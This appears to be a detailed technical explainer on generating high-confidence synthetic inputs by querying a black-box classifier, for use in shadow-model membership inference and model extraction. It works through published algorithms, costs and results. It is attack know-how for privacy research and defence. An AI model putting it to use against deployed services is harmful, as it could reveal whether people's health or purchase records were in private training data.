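# Generating high-confidence inputs by querying a classifier and thresholding its output probabilities

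## How an attacker filters queries by the model's confidence

Query-based generation collects inputs that a machine-learning classifier labels with high confidence, using only the classifier's answers to queries. The attacker makes up an input, sends it to the model, and keeps it if the largest probability returned reaches a set threshold. Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018) named the technique in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*. They considered an attacker who wants to learn something about a model's private training data but starts with none of it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) had already used a more refined version for the same purpose in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

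### What the model returns

A classifier assigns each input to one of k classes. Truex and colleagues give the example of a cancer treatment centre that trains a model on its patients' records, then lets users enter their own health data and receive a predicted outcome. An input x is a list of features, such as age, diagnosis and blood values. The output is a probability vector p = (p₁, …, pₖ) with one entry per class. The entries are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest entry, and that entry, written max(p), is the model's confidence. "Confidence in class c" means the entry for c, whether or not c is the predicted class.

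The centre can run the model on a cloud service instead of its own machines. Google Cloud's *Get online inferences and explanations* describes the usual arrangement, in which the owner deploys a trained model to an endpoint, an address where programs send requests and get immediate replies. For a classifier of tabular records, Google's reference for the service lists one reply field with the names of all the classes and another with the model's confidence in each, so a single request can return the whole vector.

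An attacker has black-box access if they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot see its parameters, gradients or training data. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a broader term, *query access*, which also covers models that generate text or images. The target model is the deployed classifier that the attacker queries. The attacker needs to know what a valid input looks like, but this is rarely an obstacle because, as Truex and colleagues point out, a few trial queries reveal the number of features, their data types and the number of classes.

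Setting a confidence threshold is a normal part of using such a service. According to Google Cloud's *interpret results*, the user decides how high a score must be before accepting a label, and the console has a slider for trying different values. An ordinary user applies the threshold to real inputs and sets aside the doubtful predictions, whereas an attacker applies it to invented inputs and discards the inputs that score below it.

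### The basic loop

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a candidate x from a proposal distribution, which is whatever rule the attacker uses for making up inputs. In the crudest case every feature gets a random value from its permitted range.
2. Send x to the target model and read p.
3. If max(p) reaches the threshold t, keep x together with its predicted class.
4. If it does not, either draw a fresh candidate or alter x, and go back to step 2.

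The attacker repeats this until there are enough kept points. Suppose the cancer centre's model has three classes, remission, stable disease and relapse, and the attacker sets t = 0.8. With invented numbers, the first three candidates might go like this:

| Candidate | Remission | Stable | Relapse | max(p) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | rejected |
| B | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.91 | kept, labelled "stable" |
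| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | rejected, or altered and tried again |

The fourth step offers a choice because a rejected candidate may have come close to passing, as C did. Drawing a new candidate would discard C, so the attacker can instead change a few of C's features at random and query again. If the new vector is (0.06, 0.10, 0.84), the altered record passes and the attacker keeps it with the label "relapse". If it is (0.20, 0.20, 0.60), the score has fallen, so the attacker goes back to C and tries a different change. This kind of search, which makes random changes to the current candidate and keeps them only if the score does not fall, is called hill climbing. Shokri and colleagues' algorithm is of this kind.

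The score can be max(p) or the confidence in one class the attacker chose beforehand. The choice matters when the attacker needs points from every class, because filtering on max(p) doesn't control how many points each class gets. A class to which the model seldom gives high scores may get very few.

The label on a kept point is only the model's output. Candidate B does not correspond to a real patient, so there is no fact about whether B's disease is stable.

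### What a threshold demands and what a point costs

The effect of a threshold depends on the number of classes. The k entries of p sum to 1, so their average is 1/k, and max(p) ≥ 1/k for every input. A threshold of 0.2 therefore rejects nothing with two classes, where the minimum of max(p) is 0.5, or with five, where it is exactly 0.2. With 100 classes the minimum is 0.01, so a threshold of 0.2 is twenty times the value a uniform vector would give.

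A threshold of 0.2 is still weak in one respect, because another class may have almost the same probability as the top class. For example, a vector with 0.20 for one class and 0.19 for another passes. The threshold by itself guarantees a gap only when it is above 0.5. If max(p) = t, the other classes share 1 − t, so the top class leads the runner-up by at least 2t − 1. At t = 0.8, the lead is at least 0.6.

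A higher threshold requires more queries. Let a be the share of candidates that pass. If the attacker draws each candidate independently, the probability that the first success comes at query n is (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹a, and the average number of queries per success is 1/a. When one candidate in a hundred passes, the attacker needs 100 queries on average to keep one, and about a million to collect 10,000. The number of queries needed also varies widely. At a = 0.01, a run of 100 queries yields no passing candidates more than a third of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

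The share a depends on the model, the threshold and the proposal distribution. Raising the threshold can lower a but never increase it. Proposals that more closely resemble the training data may increase it greatly. If independent draws almost never pass, the attacker has to alter candidates instead. The formula 1/a then no longer applies, because each candidate depends on the one before, and the number of queries needed can only be found by counting them.

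The number of queries matters because queries cost money and attract notice. Shokri and colleagues remark that providers earn their revenue mainly by charging for queries. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) write in *Inference Attacks* that providers watch for anomalous queries and cap the number per day, and that this is one of the main reasons most attacks of this family are hard to carry out in practice. If the cap were 10,000 queries a day, the million queries above would take 100 days.

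### What the attacker does with the points

The technique arose from membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. In Truex and colleagues' example, Alice has applied for a job at Bob's company. Bob has her health information, enters it into a cancer centre's service and tries to infer from the output whether the centre trained its model on her record. If it did, she has been a patient there, and Bob hires someone else whose healthcare he expects to cost less. The output can reveal whether her record was used because a classifier tends to put a training record in its true class with high confidence and a new record with less (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021, *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*).

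Bob cannot tell from one vector what "rather less" amounts to for this particular model. He needs example vectors for records the model trained on and for records it didn't, but the centre keeps its patient list private. He therefore assembles a shadow dataset, a set of labelled records that takes the place of the centre's private ones; the points from the search can serve as this. He trains a shadow model, which should behave much as the centre's model does, on one part of the dataset and holds back the rest. He then runs both parts through the shadow model, marks each resulting probability vector "in" or "out" according to whether the shadow model trained on that record, and trains a two-class model to tell the vectors apart. Finally, he queries the centre's service with Alice's record and gives the resulting vector to the two-class model.

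Shadow models remain in wide use. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) describes them as a common basis for several kinds of attack, and Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, report that leading attacks train hundreds of them. But these attackers may not all need a query search. Hu and colleagues note that most work on membership inference assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the training data and can get a shadow dataset from it. The shadow data may not even have to come from that distribution, since *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports a result by Salem and colleagues that shadow models also work when their data come from a different but similar task. The search is mainly worthwhile for an attacker who has no suitable records and no statistics from which to make them.

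A second use is model extraction, in which the attacker trains a surrogate model to copy the target model's behaviour, using the target's answers to queries. Wu and colleagues explain that attackers do this because a commercial model is expensive to build and its owner treats it as a private asset. The kept points already carry the target's labels, so they can serve as a training set, though it is less clear whether they make a good one. The attacker also has the target's answers for the rejected candidates. A vector like A's, split almost evenly between two classes, carries information about where the target switches from one label to the other, so an attacker who only wants a copy has little reason to discard it.

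Truex and colleagues suggest that a kept, high-confidence point can also serve as the seed, or starting point, for active learning, in which the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled next. Active learning suits problems where inputs are plentiful but labelling them takes a lot of work, such as training a spam filter on millions of unread emails.

An attacker may run such a search to get private data or a free copy of the model, but a researcher can also use it to see what a model has learned. The researcher collects inputs that the model assigns to one class with high confidence and looks at what they have in common.

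### The assumption behind the shadow dataset

The first of these uses depends on Shokri and colleagues' claim that records the target model classifies with high confidence "should be statistically similar to the target's training dataset". If this is true, the attacker can approximate the distribution of the private data from the model's answers alone. Otherwise, the attacker's records have high scores but no particular relation to any patient.

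The attacker needs records with a high max(p) to resemble the training records, but they may not. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct class of each training record, so similar records should tend to score high. The converse does not follow, because a classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its k classes and, in its basic form, has no class for "none of these". Even a nonsensical record gets a probability vector. A high max(p) is evidence about which class suits the input better than the rest, not about whether the input could plausibly exist.

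The proposal distribution affects the quality of the kept points as well as the number of queries needed to find them. Suppose, for example, that one random proposal in a million resembles a real patient record, and that the model scores 90 percent of such proposals above the threshold but only one in a thousand of the others. In a million queries, the attacker then keeps about one realistic record and about a thousand unrealistic ones. The model rarely gives an unrealistic record a high score, but more than 99.8 percent of the kept records are unrealistic because nearly all the proposals are.

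The search can also fail to find any confident inputs. Shokri and colleagues warn that their procedure works only if the attacker can explore the input space efficiently enough to reach such inputs, and that it may not work for a complex classifier of high-resolution images. The attacker can recognize this failure from the empty dataset, but the search can't reveal when confident records are unrealistic, because it measures only the model's confidence.

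### Adversarial examples and thresholds on known records

Two other techniques are similar to the confidence search. The first is making adversarial examples. Truex and colleagues describe an adversarial example as a benign input with the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it with high probability. The attacker starts with a particular input, has to stay close to it, and succeeds when the label changes from right to wrong. The confidence search can start from any input and move any distance from it, and there is no correct label to change.

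The second, membership inference, is easier to confuse with the confidence search because the formula is the same. Hu and colleagues list a simple form that declares a record a member of the training set if max(p) ≥ τ, where τ is a preset threshold. It relies on training having pushed the model's confidence on its training records close to 1. The attacker already holds the record, so Bob would query the centre's model once with Alice's data and compare the top score with τ to decide whether the centre trained on her record. In the confidence search, the attacker has no known record and keeps a candidate that passes, such as candidate B, without concluding that the centre trained on it.

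When Shokri and colleagues build shadow datasets from confident points, the records used to train a shadow model and the records held back have all passed the same filter. The attack model therefore cannot succeed just by learning to spot high confidence in the target's answers. It has to distinguish confident answers on training records from confident answers on records that the shadow model never trained on.

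## Confident purchase records from Google's prediction service

The basic loop doesn't specify how many features to change at once, what to do when changes stop raising the score, or whether to keep the first candidate that passes. Shokri and colleagues' Algorithm 1 specifies all three. They ran it against a classifier of shopping records that they had trained with Google's Prediction API, a cloud service of the time. They then compared the resulting records, as shadow data, with real records and with records made from feature frequencies.

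### The search, step by step

Each run of the algorithm produces at most one record, for a class c that the attacker picks beforehand. The score is the model's confidence in c.

1. Make a random record by giving every feature a value drawn uniformly from its possible values. Set the best score so far to 0, and set k, the number of features to change at a time, to its largest value, k_max.
2. Send the record to the target model and read the confidence in c.
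3. If this confidence is at least as high as the best so far, accept the record. It becomes the base for further changes, and its confidence becomes the new best. If the confidence is lower, reject the record and keep the old base.
4. If the accepted record has c as its top class and a confidence in c above the threshold, conf_min, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the confidence, return the record and stop.
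5. Otherwise, change k randomly chosen features of the base and go back to step 2. After more than rej_max rejections in a row, halve k first (rounding up), but never let it fall below a minimum, k_min.

A run that uses up its allotted iterations ends without a record, and the attacker has to start again.

In step 3, Shokri and colleagues' prose accepts a proposal only if it increases the confidence in c, but their pseudocode also accepts ties. The difference could matter at the start of a run, when a random record may get a probability for c so close to zero that most changes have no visible effect on it, especially if the service rounds its answers. Accepting ties lets the search move to other records with the same confidence instead of staying at one record until it finds a better one.

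Because k shrinks, the search makes large changes at first and smaller ones later. Early on, the base is close to random, so the attacker loses little by changing much of it. Later, the base contains features that raise the confidence in c, and changing a hundred features at once will probably undo some of them. Accepting a record resets the count of rejections but does not restore k, so the changes never get larger again within a run.

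Step 4 requires c to be the top class because a low threshold does not guarantee it. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a record with a probability of 0.25 for c and 0.40 for another class would pass, and the attacker would label it c even though the model predicts the other class.

A record that meets both conditions may still not be returned, because step 4 includes a random draw. A record with a confidence of 0.24 has a 24 percent chance of being returned. If it is not returned, it becomes the new base, and the next record to qualify must score at least as high. At confidences of about 0.24, a run needs roughly four qualifying records (1/0.24) to return one. The draw favours records that the model scores more highly, since one at 0.4 is twice as likely to be returned as one at 0.2, but it also requires the attacker to make more queries.

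### A run with invented numbers

Suppose the records have 16 yes/no features, each showing whether a customer bought a certain product, and the model sorts customers into ten groups. The attacker wants a record for group c. They start with k = 8 and use a threshold of 0.2. They set rej_max to 2, so k halves at the third rejection in a row.

| Query | k | Confidence in c | Best before | What happens |
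|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.02 | 0 | accepted: the random starting record always is |
| 2 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | rejected |
| 3 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.02 | accepted |
| 4 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.05 | rejected |
| 5 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.05 | rejected |
| 6 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.05 | rejected, third in a row, so k becomes 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | accepted |
| 8 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.11 | accepted, but another group has 0.31, so the run goes on |
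| 9 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.23 | rejected |
| 10 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.23 | accepted; c is on top, but the draw gives 0.64, so the run goes on |
| 11 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.27 | rejected |
| 12 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.27 | accepted; c is on top and the draw gives 0.12, so the run returns the record |

The record from query 11 would have passed a plain threshold filter if c was its top class, but the algorithm rejects it because it scores below the current base. The attacker has made twelve queries and obtained one record. The next run starts from a new random record.

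### The target model and the cost of the search

The shopping data came from a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Shokri and colleagues reduced each customer's history to 600 binary features, one per product, each set to 1 if the customer had bought it. This gave 197,324 records. They then clustered the customers into 100 groups with similar purchases, which were the classes the model had to predict from the 600 features.

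Shokri and colleagues uploaded 10,000 of the records to Google's service, which trained a model without letting them choose its type or settings. The model correctly labelled 99.9 percent of its training records but only 65.9 percent of records it had not seen. Such a gap is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training records that do not hold for others, and it makes membership inference easier. The attack had its highest precision on this model, out of the nine Google-trained models for which they list results. With real shadow data, its precision was 0.935, compared with 0.860 when they divided the same customers into 50 groups and 0.550 with 10 groups. They therefore tested the query search on a model that was especially vulnerable to the attack, and the results give little evidence of how well it would work on a model that overfits less.

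The search used a k_max of 128, a k_min of 4, a rej_max of 10 and a conf_min of 0.2. Because the features are binary, changing one means flipping it. The first proposals in a run flipped 128 of the 600 entries, about a fifth of the record, and the finest flipped 4, less than 1%. Going from 128 to 4 takes five halvings, each after eleven rejections in a row, so a run that reached the finest setting had used at least 55 queries on rejected proposals.

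The search produced 30,000 records at an average of 156 queries each, or about 4.7 million queries in all. Under the cap of 10,000 queries a day assumed earlier, this would have taken well over a year. The 600 yes/no features allow 2⁶⁰⁰ different records, a number with 181 digits, but the search needed to try only a tiny fraction of these because the returned probabilities showed which changes helped.

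The average confidence of the 30,000 records was only 0.24. A run of the algorithm usually ends soon after it crosses the threshold, so most records lie just above 0.2. With 100 classes, 0.24 is 24 times what a uniform vector would give, but it leaves 0.76 for the other 99 classes. The records are confident compared with random input, though there is much less support for the claim that the model scores them like typical members of their class.

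### Precision and recall by source of shadow data

Shokri and colleagues trained eight shadow models on these records. For comparison, they trained others on real purchase records that the target had not used, and 20 more on 187,300 records made from feature frequencies. To make a frequency-based record, the attacker needs to know how often customers buy each product. The attacker then draws each of the 600 entries independently at its own frequency, which takes no queries.

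The attack was the same in all three cases, with a separate attack model for each class. Shokri and colleagues applied these attack models to the Google model's outputs on real customers, half of whom were in its training data. Precision is the share of records the attack labels as members of the training data that really are members. Recall is the share of members that the attack finds. The last three columns below are calculated from the first two, for a test with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

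| Shadow data | Precision | Recall | Members found | False alarms | Share of all answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 | 9,940 | about 690 | 0.96 |
| Synthesized by querying | 0.896 | 0.526 | 5,260 | about 610 | 0.73 |
| Drawn from feature frequencies | 0.795 | 0.991 | 9,910 | about 2,560 | 0.87 |

The attack trained on records from the query search was nearly as precise as the one trained on real data, and clearly more precise than the one trained on records generated from feature frequencies. But it missed almost half of the members, while the other two missed about one in a hundred. Precision doesn't reflect these misses because it is calculated only from the records that the attack declares to be members.

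Shokri and colleagues' introduction reports that the attack is 90 percent accurate against Google-trained models when the shadow data are fully synthetic. That figure matches the attack's precision, 0.896. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all answers that are right, is about 73 percent on a balanced test, where guessing would get 50. The 94 percent median "accuracy" they report for real shadow data is also a precision, the median over the classes, but the difference matters little there because recall was close to 1.

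An attack with such low recall could still serve an attacker who needs a few reliable identifications, but not an employer who wants to screen out every former patient. Suppose Bob, from the earlier example, had trained his attack on queried records and got the same error rates. If the attack classified Alice's record as part of the training data, it would be right about nine times in ten. If it classified her record as absent, it would be right only about two times in three, compared with 99 times in 100 with real shadow data.

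Both figures also depend on half of the test records being members. If one record in a hundred were a member, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.08 with queried shadow data and 0.13 with real data, so most of the people the attack picked out would not have been in the training set. This lowers the value of all three attacks.

A single pair of precision and recall figures describes an attack at only one threshold. An attack model typically returns a probability of membership, and the attacker chooses how high it must be to call a record a member. The attack trained on queried records may simply have been stricter than the one trained on feature frequencies, in which case a lower threshold would have found more members but also raised more false alarms. Without results at several thresholds, one cannot tell which of the two synthetic datasets carried more information about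 membership.

### Possible reasons for the missed members

The comparison was slightly uneven because the attack using queried records had 8 shadow models, while the one using feature frequencies had 20. Shokri and colleagues expect more shadow models to make the attack more accurate. However, in *ML-Leaks* (2018), Salem and colleagues raised the number of shadow models from one to ten on four datasets and saw no significant change in precision or recall. Their attack was simpler, with a single attack model that used only the three largest probabilities, and their shadow data was real. Still, the difference between 20 shadow models and 8 is unlikely to account for a fall in recall from 0.99 to 0.53.

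The number of records is harder to dismiss. If each shadow model trained on 10,000 records and held back another 10,000, the split Shokri and colleagues used for this dataset, then each used two thirds of the 30,000 queried records, and the eight models' data must have overlapped heavily. The 187,300 records generated from feature frequencies allowed much more variety.

Another possibility is that the queried records were too artificial. A shadow model may memorize odd combinations of purchases and give them very high confidence, but give much lower confidence to equally odd combinations it has not seen. An attack model trained on these outputs would learn to associate membership with very high confidence. The target model might be less confident on the records of real customers in its training data, so the attack would miss many of them while raising few false alarms. This explanation fits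 the pattern in the table, but so would others, and Shokri and colleagues did not test it.

### Classes with few training records

The overall precision of 0.896 averages very uneven results. For most classes, the attack trained on queried records had precision close to that of the attack trained on real data, but for a few classes its precision was below 0.1. Each of these classes made up less than 0.6 percent of the target's training data, and some had fewer than 30 of the 10,000 records, compared with an average of 100 per class.

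According to Shokri and colleagues, the target model was trained on too few examples of these classes to model them with confidence, which made it very hard for the search to find representatives among so many possible records. The algorithm uses the same threshold for every class. For a common class, confidence may rise along many paths as the record acquires typical purchases. For a rare class, it may stay near zero for almost all records, so the run either uses up its iterations or ends on an unusual combination that happens to score above 0.2. The shadow models and the attack model for that class then learn from those unusual combinations.

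A precision below 0.1 is much worse than guessing, which would give about 0.5 if members and non-members of the class are equally common in the test. The attack models for these classes must have learned rules that tended to give the wrong answer for real customers. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, though, because a class with 30 members offers few records to test, and a handful of them can change the precision a lot.

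Shokri and colleagues found that membership inference is generally more precise for classes with fewer training records. An attacker with real shadow data can therefore expect good results on many of the small classes, but one who relies on the search does worst on the smallest. The attacker also doesn't know the class sizes. If runs for a class take far more queries than usual, or often return nothing, the results for that class are probably unreliable, but this is only a hint.

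Rare classes cannot explain why the attack missed 47.4 percent of the members. Each of these classes holds less than 0.6 percent of the training data, so it would take at least 79 of them to contain that many members, but Shokri and colleagues saw very low precision in only a few. Most of the missed members must have belonged to classes with high precision.

### Whether the attack only detects confidence

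Shokri and colleagues answer the objection that the attack merely detects confidence by noting that the held-back records passed the same filter as the training records. The target model scores the candidates for this filter, but the attack model learns from the shadow models' outputs. A held-back record that the target model placed in class c with a confidence of 0.24 may get a quite different output vector from a shadow model that was not trained on it. The shadow models' outputs can therefore still differ between training and held-back records, and the attack model learns this difference.

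The reply shows that the attack model has a real pattern to learn, but not that a pattern learned from synthetic records applies to real customers. The empirical results were mixed. The attack was usually right when it classified a customer as a member, so some of what the model learned did apply, but the low recall suggests that some of it did not.

Detecting confidence is also less of a problem than the objection suggests. One of the attacks in Salem and colleagues' *ML-Leaks* uses only the simple threshold test for membership. To choose the threshold without real data, they sent the target random records, made by flipping a fair coin for each binary feature or giving each pixel of an image a random value. They treated these records as stand-ins for non-members and set the threshold near the top of the confidences the target returned for them. They report that the same percentile worked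 well across the datasets they tested.

Each run of Algorithm 1 on purchase data starts from the same kind of random record that this attack uses. Salem and colleagues used these records to learn how confident the model is about meaningless input, and did not need to improve them with further queries. Algorithm 1 uses 156 queries on each record, whereas their method needs only a sample of random points. But it also requires sensible limits for every feature, so they could not apply it to their census and news datasets.

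### Images and features that are not binary

Shokri and colleagues report no experiment to support their warning about high-resolution images. They attacked image classifiers, including ones for colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, but trained the shadow models for those attacks on real images. The purchase model is the only target for which they report results with queried records.

They had good reason to expect trouble with pictures. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and one of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million. Each value can take many levels, while a purchase feature takes only two. A single pixel also reveals much less about what a picture shows than a single product may reveal about a customer's group, so random changes to scattered pixels do little to raise the classifier's confidence and guide the search. The search may stall at low confidence or need far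 more queries than anyone would pay for.

It is less clear how far the method extends to other kinds of records. Salem and colleagues write in *ML-Leaks* that it can be applied only to data with binary features, and add in a footnote that they confirmed this with Shokri and colleagues. But the search Shokri and colleagues describe flips binary features and draws new values for the rest, so it can also run on features such as age or blood pressure. The footnote may mean that the method had worked only on binary features, since the purchase experiment used no other kind. That gives reason to doubt whether the method would work on the cancer centre's records, which mix numbers with categories.

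### The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending machine-learning models, includes a function that runs a version of this search. IBM gave the library to the Linux Foundation's AI group in July 2020. The function takes a target classifier and the number of records wanted, generates the records with a hill climb modelled on Shokri and colleagues' algorithm, trains shadow models on them, and returns the shadow models' outputs labelled "in" or "out". By default, it trains three shadow models and uses half of the records for training.

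Some of the defaults in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox differ from the settings in the purchase experiment:

| Setting | Purchase experiment | Toolbox default |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum confidence in the chosen class | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Features changed at the start | 128 of 600 | half of all features |
| Shadow models | 8 | 3 |

The higher threshold of 0.4 will usually take more queries to reach. On a model with 100 classes, it also makes the failure on rare classes more likely, because a class whose confidence seldom reaches 0.2 will reach 0.4 even less often. With only a few classes, 0.4 is a fairly low threshold, since three equally likely classes would each get 0.33.

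A climb from an unlucky random record may never reach the required confidence, so the Toolbox's function retries with a new random record, up to six times by default. The queries used in failed attempts count toward the attacker's total.

The developers' most useful warning is about categories. Programmers often store a category in one-hot form, with one column for each value, a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A patient with blood group B might have the entries (0, 1, 0, 0) in the columns for A, B, AB and O. By default, the Toolbox treats every column as a separate feature and fills it with a random number between 0 and 1. The result could be (0.31, 0.87, 0.12, 0.55), which matches no blood group. The search can still reach high confidence from there without ever producing a valid record.

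Users can fix this by supplying two functions, one that generates a valid random record and one that changes a given number of features while keeping the record valid. The developers ask for this only when the data has one-hot features, but the purchase data would need it too, because each purchase must be recorded as 0 or 1 and the default would produce values like 0.63. With the defaults, a user would be repeating Shokri and colleagues' search on a kind of input absent from the target model's training data.

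### Google's service and later tests

Nobody can repeat the original experiment on the same service, because Google shut down the Prediction API on April 30, 2018. Google sent its users to Cloud Machine Learning Engine, which later became AI Platform. According to Apache Airflow's guide *Google Cloud AI Platform Operators*, Google has since deprecated the old versions in favour of Vertex AI. A new attempt would have to use a model trained by different software, and that model might overfit more or less than the original.

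Salem and colleagues came closest to a replication while the Prediction API was still running. They ran Shokri and colleagues' published code with ten shadow models and compared it with their own simpler attack. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, the original attack reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94, and the simpler one reached 0.95 on both. This supports the shadow-model method but doesn't test the query search, because the shadow data were real records from the half of each dataset not used for the target model.

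They left the search out because they thought 156 queries per record too expensive and too likely to alert the provider. Instead, they trained the shadow model on real data on a different subject. This can work because the shadow model only has to show how a model's largest probabilities differ between records it has trained on and records it hasn't, and no longer has to imitate the target. They found that this difference often looks similar across quite different datasets.

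They also tried this on Google's service, attacking a purchase model with 100 classes. With a shadow model trained on records of places people had visited, the attack reached a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78, compared with 0.90 and 0.89 when the shadow data came from the purchase dataset itself. On a balanced test, 0.80 and 0.78 mean that about 79 percent of answers are right, compared with 73 percent for Shokri and colleagues' queried records. The two experiments use different attack models and split the data differently, so the six-point gap is weak evidence that the location data works better. But that data required no queries, and an attacker who already has such a dataset would need a good reason to make millions of queries instead.

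The choice of a dataset to borrow is a weak point of this approach. Salem and colleagues show that the transfer fails between some pairs of datasets because members and non-members do not form clear groups. An attacker with no records from the target's training data cannot easily check whether their own pair has this problem. The search at least generates its records by querying the model under attack.

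Current testing tools still use shadow models, but their users often don't need to search for high-confidence records. *Membership inference*, a guide from the security-testing software maker Dreadnode, lists Shokri and colleagues' attack among several newer ones and tells users to start with records they know are in the training data and records they know are not. A company testing its own model has both. An older library, spring-epfl's *mia*, implements the original shadow-model attack for two common programming frameworks, but its developers no longer maintain it.

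Researchers have also tried to do without real records when attacking synthetic data, which some organizations generate from private records and publish in their place. An attacker who wants to know whether a certain person was among the private records can train shadow generators, some with that person's record and some without, and learn how their output differs. This normally requires real records from a similar population, a requirement that *Synthetic is all you need* (2023) aims to remove. The attacker's task is easier than it was with the purchase model, because the organization has already published a table of artificial records and the attacker doesn't have to extract them one at a time through queries.

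## A threshold search followed by sampling in a cube, and how good the records must be

Shokri and colleagues' search used an average of 156 queries for each purchase record. Truex and colleagues describe a procedure that could require considerably fewer. Once a search has found one confident point, the attacker draws more records from a small region around it and gives them all the same label, without querying the target model again. The procedure combines two of the four methods that Truex and colleagues list for building a shadow dataset.

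### Four ways to build a shadow dataset

In statistics-based generation, the attacker draws each feature at random from known statistics about the population, such as the ages of cancer patients. They can draw the features independently or account for relationships between them, such as diseases that often occur together. In active learning-based generation, the attacker starts with many unlabelled records and labels a representative few, then an automated process extends the labels to the rest.

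Query-based generation is the basic threshold filter described earlier. In region-based generation, the attacker starts with a labelled record, creates new records within a set distance of it, and gives them the same label.

The right method for an attacker depends on what they know about the training data. Truex and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box knowledge of the data, but in all three cases the attacker has only black-box access to the model.

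| Knowledge of the training data | Example for the cancer centre | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: public information only | Government figures on how often each age group gets certain cancers | Statistics-based, combined with query-based |
| Grey-box: statistics about this particular dataset | The average age of the centre's own patients | Statistics-based |
| White-box: some real records, possibly noisy or leaked | Part of the centre's patient database | Active learning-based or region-based |

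An attacker with only public statistics has less reason to trust them, because the centre's patients may differ from cancer patients in general. The attacker can partly make up for this by querying the target model. An attacker with a few real records can expand them into a larger set.

### The search and the cube

Region-based generation needs a labelled record to start from, which an attacker with only public information doesn't have. Truex and colleagues get one from a confidence search:

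1. Draw a starting point at random, using whatever is known about the features, and send it to the target model.
2. If max(p) reaches the threshold, accept the point. Otherwise, change it at random and query again.
3. After a set number of changes without success, abandon the point and go back to step 1.
4. Construct a hyper-cube around the accepted point. This is the set of all records in which every feature is within a fixed distance of its value at the accepted point. With two features, it is a square.
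5. Draw records at random from the hyper-cube, label each with the predicted class of the accepted point, and add them all to the shadow dataset. Go back to step 1 until there are enough.

If a search takes Q queries and the attacker draws s records from the cube, each record takes an average of Q/(s + 1) queries. With Shokri and colleagues' average of 156 queries per search and nine records per cube, this would be 15.6 queries per record. A dataset of 30,000 records would then take 468,000 queries instead of about 4.7 million, or 47 days instead of 468 under the cap of 10,000 a day assumed earlier. Truex and colleagues let the attacker choose the threshold, the size of the random changes, the width of the cube and the number of records per cube.

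### Random changes with and without a rule for rejecting them

Shokri and colleagues' algorithm rejects a change that lowers the confidence. Truex and colleagues mention no such rule and write only that the attacker updates the point randomly and queries again. Taken literally, this is a random walk that uses the returned probabilities only to check whether the current point passes the threshold.

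Undoing changes that lower the model's confidence can save a very large number of queries. Suppose a record has ten yes/no features, the confidence rises with each feature that matches a certain pattern, and only a record that matches on all ten passes the threshold. A random record matches on about five. If the attacker flips one randomly chosen feature per query and undoes every flip that lowers the confidence, correcting the other five takes about 23 queries on average (10/5 + 10/4 + 10/3 + 10/2 + 10/1). If the attacker keeps every flip, it takes about 1,180, because later flips often reverse the useful ones. Drawing an entirely new record each time would take 1,024 on average. With 20 features, of which ten are wrong at the start, flipping features and undoing the bad flips takes about 59 queries, while drawing new records takes about a million.

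The random walk is good enough when many inputs pass. If a two-class model is confident about a third of all inputs, almost any method will find one quickly. The walk also can't get stuck, as a climb can, at a point where every small change lowers the confidence. Truex and colleagues may have left the rule out of a short description, and an attacker can add it without making extra queries.

### Copied labels near a class boundary

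A model with two features shows where copied labels go wrong. Suppose the features are tumour size x₁ and the level of a blood marker x₂, both scaled from 0 to 1, and the classes are relapse and remission. Suppose also that the model's confidence in relapse is 1/(1 + e^(−10(x₁ + x₂ − 1))). The boundary between the classes is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where both have a probability of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, a point passes the threshold for relapse if its features add up to at least 1.14.

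The table shows what happens when the attacker accepts a point and samples evenly from a square around it. The half-width is the most that either feature can differ from its value at the accepted point.

| Accepted point | Confidence in relapse | Half-width | Samples the model would label "remission" | Samples with confidence in relapse below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.55) | 0.82 | 0.1 | 3% | 44% |
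| (0.60, 0.55) | 0.82 | 0.2 | 20% | 47% |
| (0.80, 0.70) | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0% | under 1% |

Around the first point, a wide square extends well across the boundary, so a fifth of the records get a label the model would not have given them. Even in the narrow square, nearly half the records would have failed the threshold. Points like this one are probably common, because the search stops as soon as a point passes. Most of Shokri and colleagues' purchase records also lay just above the threshold.

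The attacker could raise the threshold, which requires more queries, or make the square narrower, which makes the samples more alike. It would be better to query each sample once and use the label the model returns. When the search is long, this takes only slightly more queries than copying labels without checking them. For example, after a search of 156 queries, checking nine samples raises the total to 165, or from 15.6 to 16.5 per record.

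Wrong labels could distort the attack as well as the shadow model. A shadow model can learn a wrongly labelled record only by memorizing it, so its confidence in the given label will be high if it trained on the record and low if it did not. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, saw this effect when they gave 1,000 images random new labels and added them to a training set of 50,000. They could tell much more easily from a model's confidence whether it had trained on one of these images than on an ordinary one. An attack model trained on such records would learn a larger difference in confidence between members and non-members than the target model shows for real patients.

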